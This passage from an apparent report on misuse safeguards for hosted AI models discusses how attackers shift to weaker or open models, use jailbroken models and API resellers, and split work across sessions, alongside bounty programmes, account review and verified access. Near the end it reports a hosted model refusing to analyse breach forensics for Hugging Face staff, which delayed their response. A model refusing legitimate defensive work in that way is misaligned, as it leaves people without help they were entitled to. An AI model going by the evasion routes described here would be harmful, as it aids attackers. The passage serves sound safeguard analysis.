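| Strong on both hosted models | 100 − 60 = 40 | 80 − 60 = 20 | 70 | 70 |

Strong protection on the leading model reduces the attacker's gain by only 15 units, because the weaker hosted model is nearly as good. Making that protection perfect would add nothing, since the attacker has already switched to the weaker model. If both alternatives were worth only 20 units, the same protection would reduce the attacker's gain by 50. A safeguard on one model is most useful when that model can do something the others can't.

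This helps explain the disagreement over Amazon's report. If a much smaller model can produce the same results, even a perfect block on Fable 5 takes very little away from an attacker. A block could make a large difference for abilities that only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have, at least until other models have them too.

Other models may catch up soon. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (July 2026) reported that open-weight models were approaching the hacking abilities of the leading companies' models, and that underground markets were selling jailbroken models and AI hacking services. Protection on hosted models is also very uneven, so attackers can easily switch to a less protected one. *AI Security Leaderboard* found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for some companies' models and none for others.

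In late 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported an increase since September in attacks that use AI agents (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used software designed for authorised security testing, together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API is the connection through which programs use a hosted model, and a reseller sells access to it through somebody else's account. The NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that ordinary security measures could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

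This is consistent with displacement but doesn't prove it. Attackers may choose open models because they are cheap, and might do so even if hosted models had no safeguards. Resellers might attract customers with lower prices or anonymity. To measure displacement, researchers would need to check whether the use of other models rises after a company strengthens its safeguards, and whether the same attackers are responsible.

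One company can't tell from its own records whether a safeguard has reduced misuse overall. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models, and that more capable attackers may go elsewhere. If Anthropic recorded less misuse after adding a classifier, the attackers might have given up, found a way to avoid detection or switched to another model.

### Finding and fixing weaknesses

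A company that runs a hosted service can keep learning about attacks after release. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks. It was also setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

Researchers in a bounty program look for the weaknesses its rules reward. The bounty before Fable 5's launch produced no universal jailbreaks, but the government had Amazon's much narrower finding within three days of the release. The severity scale may help, because a company could use it to reward narrow jailbreaks in proportion to the harm they make possible. This would also give researchers a reason to report harmful answers rather than easily obtained ones that only break a rule.

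Retraining may not take up most of the time a company needs to repair a classifier after such a report. For the biology update, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules and consulting experts before it made new training data and retrained the classifier. A developer can block a broad area around a dangerous technique almost at once, but it takes longer to find a boundary that stops the technique and lets legitimate work through.

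### Accounts and verified users

In the Android television case, the user began with a home network and ended with thousands of devices, while the model repeatedly refused. A system that reviewed the account could have treated those refusals as a warning and stopped the user from starting again in a new session. Reviewing sessions together is also the best way to catch attackers who split a project across them.

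In Anthropic's study of misuse, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) compared the activities of 832 accounts from a year of investigations with a standard catalogue of attack techniques. According to Mishcon de Reya, Anthropic found signs that AI was helping less skilled attackers to operate like much more capable ones. Talos also found that AI let novices do more, but their results were often poor, and what attackers could achieve still depended largely on their existing skill.

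The number of accounts a company investigates or bans doesn't measure how much harm it prevents. A banned user may open another account, and resellers make this easier by standing between the attacker and the company. If a reseller's account serves many customers, its history mixes their requests, and banning it may just move them all to a replacement account. A more useful measure would be how long banned users take to regain access and how much they pay for it.

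Account review also depends on keeping data, which many businesses dislike. Anthropic required 30 days' retention for Fable 5. It has since let eligible customers use the model with no retention while it introduces a system in which businesses store the records in their own cloud accounts. Automated checks can still detect misuse, but by default the customer carries out any human review. That works if an outsider has stolen an honest customer's access, but it seems much weaker if the customer is the attacker.

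Verified access deals more directly with false claims of permission, because the company checks who the user is before allowing the work. In Bayes' rule, successful verification can be much stronger evidence than an unsupported claim. Suppose that one applicant in 100 is malicious, and that 80% of honest applicants pass the checks but only 2% of malicious ones do (invented figures again). The odds that a verified user is malicious are then

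$$\frac{1}{99}\times\frac{0.02}{0.80}\approx\frac{1}{3{,}960}.$$

Verification would have reduced the share of malicious users about fortyfold. The company could then relax its safeguards for verified users without making the same abilities available to everyone. It would still need to monitor these users, since criminals can steal verified accounts and would have good reason to try.

Anthropic offers access to Mythos 5.1 through separate programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Each relaxes only the safeguards that affect the user's work, so a verified biologist doesn't also get unrestricted help with hacking. But when the company announced the model, only a set of US organisations had access. The company published no figures on how many applicants pass the checks or how often verified users misuse their access, so the benefit of these programmes is plausible but unmeasured.

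Slow or limited verification can leave defenders without help when they urgently need it. In July 2026, according to Cisco Talos, intruders broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The hosted model that its staff relied on refused to analyse forensic data from the breach, which delayed their response. Verified access that takes days to approve is of little use during an attack, so organisations that may need it have to obtain it in advance.
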